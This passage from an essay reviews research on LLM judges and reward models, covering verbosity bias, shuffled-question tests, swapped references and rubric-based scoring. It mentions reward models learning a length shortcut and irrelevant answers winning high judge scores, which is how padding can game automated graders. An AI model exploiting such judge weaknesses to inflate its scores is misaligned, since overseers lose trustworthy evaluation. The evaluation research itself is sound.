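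Length may also be confounded with authorship. If most of the long answers came from models and most of the short ones from people, comparing long and short answers largely means comparing AI and human writing. The judges could be responding to a confident tone, varied vocabulary or tidy structure rather than length. Comparing long and short answers by the same kind of author, and human and AI answers of the same length, would help separate the two effects.

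Questions also differ in how detailed an answer they need. An unrestricted shuffle pairs some short answers with questions that need a full explanation, so these answers look inadequate as well as irrelevant. Swapping questions only between answers of similar length avoids this.

The cleanest control combines the shuffle with padding. Researchers take an answer a, make a padded version a<sup>+</sup>, and show the judge both under the same wrong question:

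$$B_{wrong} = E\,[\,S(q_j,a^{+}) - S(q_j,a)\,], \quad j \neq i$$

The original and padded versions of a shuffled answer have the same source and the same irrelevant content, so only the padding can explain a higher score, provided the edit doesn't change the style or formatting. Repeating the measurement with the correct question would show whether padding helps more when the answer is irrelevant. This design removes most of the objections and needs only one extra edit per answer.

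Human scores for the shuffled pairs would settle how much of the pattern is reasonable. If experts also penalise long answers less, the judges' undeserved leniency is only the part that exceeds theirs:

$$\Delta_{excess} = \Delta_{judge} - \Delta_{human}$$

Suppose the experts' scores fall by 5.0 points for long answers and 6.0 for short ones. Their Δ is then 1.0, so the excess in the invented example is 3.0 points instead of 4.0. In the preprint, the experts' scores for the answers didn't correlate with length, so long irrelevant answers probably wouldn't fool them. But scoring a mismatched answer is a different task from scoring a plausible one, so this prediction needs testing on the pairs the judges scored.

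The experts would also need clear instructions, because a gold judgment can have the same fault as the judge. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes a benchmark item with a simple yes-or-no question. The official label gives 2 points to the correct answer, "no", and 4 points to a jumble of unrelated questions, so a judge that agreed with it would look accurate.

### Mismatched questions, missing questions

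The largest related experiment found much better behaviour. Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, tested 26 models that handle images as well as text, and ran four of them both with and without extended reasoning. The judges scored answers to questions about an image from 1 to 10. The researchers then replaced the question or the image with an unrelated one, or removed it, and measured the drop as a share of the largest drop possible:

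$$\text{BD} = E\left[\frac{\max(y-\hat y,\,0)}{y-1}\right]$$

Here y is the original score and ŷ is the score after the change. A value of 1 means every score fell to the minimum, and 0 means none fell. In the invented example, the value is 0.07 for long answers and 0.69 for short ones.

| Change to the input | Average | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated question | 0.976 | 0.982 | 0.987 | 1.000 |
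| No question | 0.317 | 0.278 | 0.589 | 0.211 |
| Unrelated image | 0.516 | 0.955 | 0.959 | 0.296 |
| No image | 0.287 | 0.912 | 0.680 | 0.192 |
| No question, no image | 0.547 | 0.988 | 0.917 | 0.200 |

Newer models have since replaced the three in the table, which all used reasoning. Answers paired with an unrelated question scored close to the minimum. The published figures don't separate long answers from short ones, but an average of 0.976 makes it unlikely that a large group kept its scores. If a quarter of the answers had been scored like the long answers in the invented example, the average could not have exceeded 0.77.

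So LLM judges in general don't overlook irrelevance in long answers, and the preprint's result must depend on its judges, prompt, questions or answers. The questions are a plausible explanation. *MM-JudgeBias* uses new, detailed questions written to require the image, so a random substitute was probably an obvious mismatch. This resembles a shuffle across topics, where overlap can do little to protect a long answer.

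Removing the question lowered scores much less than replacing it. GPT-5.1 gave every answer the minimum score when it was paired with an unrelated question, but with no question at all, scores fell by only 21% of the maximum possible drop. The judge can often infer the question from the answer and score the answer against that, so the smaller drop doesn't show that the judge ignores the question.

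A missing question might also make the task impossible, which would make any score arbitrary. To check this, Lee, Park and Im let three judges decline to score. The judges declined in 6.5% to 26.1% of cases, and when they did score, they penalised missing inputs even less than before. Telling the judge to inspect the question, the image and the answer in turn modestly raised the average reliability across all the benchmark's tests, from 0.612 to 0.645 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.660 to 0.726 for a small Qwen model.

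Reward models show the same contrast between a missing question and a wrong one. Developers train these models to output a score directly, usually for use in training or in choosing among several answers. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested four of them on mathematics problems. In one experiment, a small Llama model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and a reward model picked the one it scored highest.

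| How the solution was chosen | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One solution, no choice | 24.8% |
| Best of eight, with the question | 35.2% |
| Best of eight, question removed | 32.2% |
| Best of eight, questions shuffled | 24.0% |

The reward model kept about 70% of the benefit of choosing among solutions when the question was removed, but none of it when the question was replaced with the wrong one. Xu, Dong and colleagues infer that reward models check whether a solution is internally consistent and do little to check whether it answers the problem. The result for missing questions fits that view, since a solution usually repeats the numbers it needs and a reader could spot an algebra mistake without seeing the problem. The result for shuffled questions is harder to explain this way, because a model that used only the solution should have chosen just as well with the wrong question.

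This experiment also differs from the preprint's shuffle in that it measures whether the reward model still ranks the solutions correctly, not whether their scores stay high. Every solution is irrelevant to the wrong question, so even an ideal judge would have no reason to rank one above another.

The researchers measured changes in the scores themselves for one small reward model. Removing the question changed the scores least. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, altering the numbers in the question changed the scores more than substituting an entirely different question did. This may be because the model treats an obviously unrelated question much like a missing one, but the experiment doesn't test this.

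An earlier paper, *RRM* (2024), suggests how training could teach a model to reward length regardless of the question. It separates the part of a preference that depends on the prompt from artifacts such as length. If the longer answer wins in 80% of the training pairs, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy on them by always choosing the longer answer, and ordinary training doesn't always distinguish that shortcut from real judgment. Prompted judges also learn from preference data at some stage, so they may learn the same shortcut.

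### Passing the shuffle and still rewarding padding

A judge can score irrelevant answers correctly and still favour long answers when they are relevant. Suppose it gives every irrelevant answer a 1, and gives relevant answers a fair score plus one point if they are long. In a shuffle, long answers fall from 8.5 to 1 and short ones from 7.5 to 1. Long answers lose more, so the difference Δ is −1.0 and the shuffle shows no sign of verbosity bias. But the judge would still prefer a padded answer to the original whenever both addressed the question.

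Nearly all the multimodal judges gave irrelevant answers much lower scores, but when Lee, Park and Im gave five of them pairs of answers with the same meaning, some strongly preferred the wordier one. A model in training or on a leaderboard usually does address the question, so padding that raises a relevant answer's score is a much more common problem than an answer to the wrong question.

The system in *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* did well on both tests. Pasting a second copy of the answer after the first lowered the average score from 3.11 to 2.82. Adding a summary of the scenario made the answers 77% longer but barely changed the average, which was 3.12. The only addition that raised scores more than that was a stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental, which took the average to 3.28. That sentence has some content, so a small increase isn't clearly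 an error.

### Identical answers and swapped references

Another way to remove legitimate reasons for a preference is to give a judge two identical answers. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) takes its title from the signal that a light sensor gives off in the dark. In the main experiment, two Qwen models each judged 102 pairs of identical answers under two prompts and called a tie every time.

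In an earlier experiment, Llama 3.1 8B called a tie on all 40 pairs of identical ordinary answers, but picked a winner in all 40 pairs of empty answers and all 40 pairs that contained only spaces. The average false preference rate was 67%, but the rate was 0% for ordinary answers and 100% for blank ones. Each set of 40 blank pairs repeated a single prompt, so the 80 blank pairs tested only two distinct inputs.

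Identical answers have the same length, so this test can't reveal verbosity bias. A judge that always called a tie would also get a perfect result, so Usami and colleagues tested whether the judges could pick the better answer when there was one. Qwen2.5-32B picked it only 58.8% of the time under the stricter prompt, compared with 82.4% under the neutral prompt. The shuffle has a similar problem, because a judge that gives every answer a 3 will show no drop for either group. Any shuffle test should therefore also check that the judge separates good relevant answers from bad ones.

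Usami and colleagues also point to earlier work in which answers unrelated to the instruction won high scores on benchmarks with LLM judges.

When the reference answer is swapped instead of the question, some judges often fail to grade by it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, gave 13 judges factual questions with a reference answer, then replaced the reference with a wrong one. Under the instructions, an answer counted as correct if it matched the new reference. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the new reference was a random term of the same general type. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 96.0% to 36.2%, while GPT-5 barely changed, from 97.6% to 95.3%.

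The most common error was rejecting an answer that matched the reference. This error nearly disappeared when the swapped reference agreed with the judge's prior knowledge, so the judges could follow the instructions but tended to rely on their own knowledge when the reference contradicted it. Some of this is sensible, since a random reference can be absurd and a careful human marker might assume it was a printing error.

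A judge may give more weight to whether a statement is true than to what the prompt provides. A long, accurate answer would then keep a high score when shuffled to the wrong question, as in the ibuprofen example. Shuffling answers that contain factual errors would help separate the effect of accuracy from that of length. If long but false answers also kept high scores, accuracy could not be the reason.

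### Giving relevance its own score

A response paired with the wrong question can still be fluent, coherent and factually correct, so a judge has to assess relevance separately from these qualities. *Systematic assessment of text summarization methods for biomedical literature* gives a reason to doubt that LLM judges do this, because its LLM panel barely distinguished between coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency with the source.

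If that holds for other judges, a relevance score may offer little protection, because polished writing would raise it along with the other scores. But the data were poorly suited to showing whether the judge could tell the dimensions apart. The 80 summaries came from four systems of very different quality, and the experts rated the two strong systems far above the two weak ones on all four dimensions. Even a judge that separated the dimensions perfectly would have produced highly correlated scores. The results lack a comparison with the correlations between the experts' own scores on different dimensions.

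In at least one case, the experts did separate the dimensions, giving one weak system an average of 3.67 for fluency and only 1.54 for relevance. Shuffling question-response pairs would produce thousands of such cases, since it leaves fluency unchanged and removes most of the relevance. A judge that scored dimensions separately should lower only one or two of its scores on these pairs.

A more demanding approach is to list what a good answer to the question must contain. Baek, Hur and Kim (2026) tested this in *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making*, using treatment recommendations for 16 fictional patients with type 2 diabetes. Four open models wrote the recommendations, and the same four scored them out of 100 on seven clinical questions. They scored every recommendation once from their own knowledge and once with a patient-specific rubric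 that three diabetes specialists had checked.

Without the rubric, the average score was between 74 and 78 on all seven questions. With it, the averages ranged from 27 to 66. The researchers had given some of the models writing recommendations reference documents to consult, and others only the patient's details. The rubric made the judges more sensitive to this difference, and the score gap between the two groups was 1.76 to 5.10 times as large as without it.

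The narrow range of scores, 74 to 78, seems to reflect a general impression of competence, which might also keep the score of a long, irrelevant answer high. With a patient-specific rubric, an answer about a different patient should fail most of the items, however well it reads. Baek and colleagues didn't shuffle their pairs, but scoring shuffled pairs with and without the rubric would test this directly.

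However, their result doesn't isolate the effect of the rubric's content. With the rubric, the judge scored each element and the researchers combined the scores, but without it, the judge gave a single number. Breaking a score into parts could spread the results out on its own, and the rubric scores did vary more in general, with an interquartile range 1.68 to 3.67 times as wide. A fairer comparison would have the judge score the same number of generic elements, such as safety and completeness, for each patient.

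A larger gap isn't necessarily more accurate, either. The researchers based the rubrics on the American Diabetes Association's treatment guidelines. If the reference documents overlapped with those guidelines, the better-informed models would have had an advantage on exactly the points the rubrics rewarded. Those models may well have given better advice, but we would need scores from specialists to show how much better.

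In Pakull and colleagues' audit of German hospital documents, most judge models agreed less with the experts when the instructions spelled out how to apply each criterion. The two findings are compatible because a list of what the right treatment plan contains gives the judge new information, while a longer definition of "complete" or "correct" mainly gives it more rules to follow.

Judges can also fail to apply a specific criterion they are given. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, took criteria from HealthBench and had Mistral-7B write one answer that met each criterion and one that violated it. Qwen2.5-7B, an older and fairly small judge, correctly reversed its verdict between the two answers in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. If a reversal counts only when the judge passes the good answer and fails the bad one, tossing a coin for each answer would score 25%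 on average. The researchers checked the answers, but they acknowledge that some of the failures may come from ambiguous criteria or from answers that didn't meet or violate the criterion as intended.

Reversing the criterion while keeping the answer changed the verdict even less often, in 16.8% of cases for answers by a Gemma model and 32.2% for answers by a Llama model. Some of the unchanged verdicts may be right. For example, an answer that never mentions dosage fails both "recommends a low dose" and "recommends a high dose".

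Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the criteria alone, and it did better than chance. They see this as a sign that a rubric's wording influences the verdict. But some criteria are harder to meet than others, so a fair judge's verdicts would also be partly predictable from the criteria. The unchanged verdicts are better evidence, because the researchers compared each criterion or answer with its own opposite. They suggest that a relevance rubric needs to be tested before anyone uses it to interpret a shuffle. The judge should give high relevance scores to answers paired with their own questions and low scores to short, obviously mismatched answers, where length can't be the reason for a mistake.
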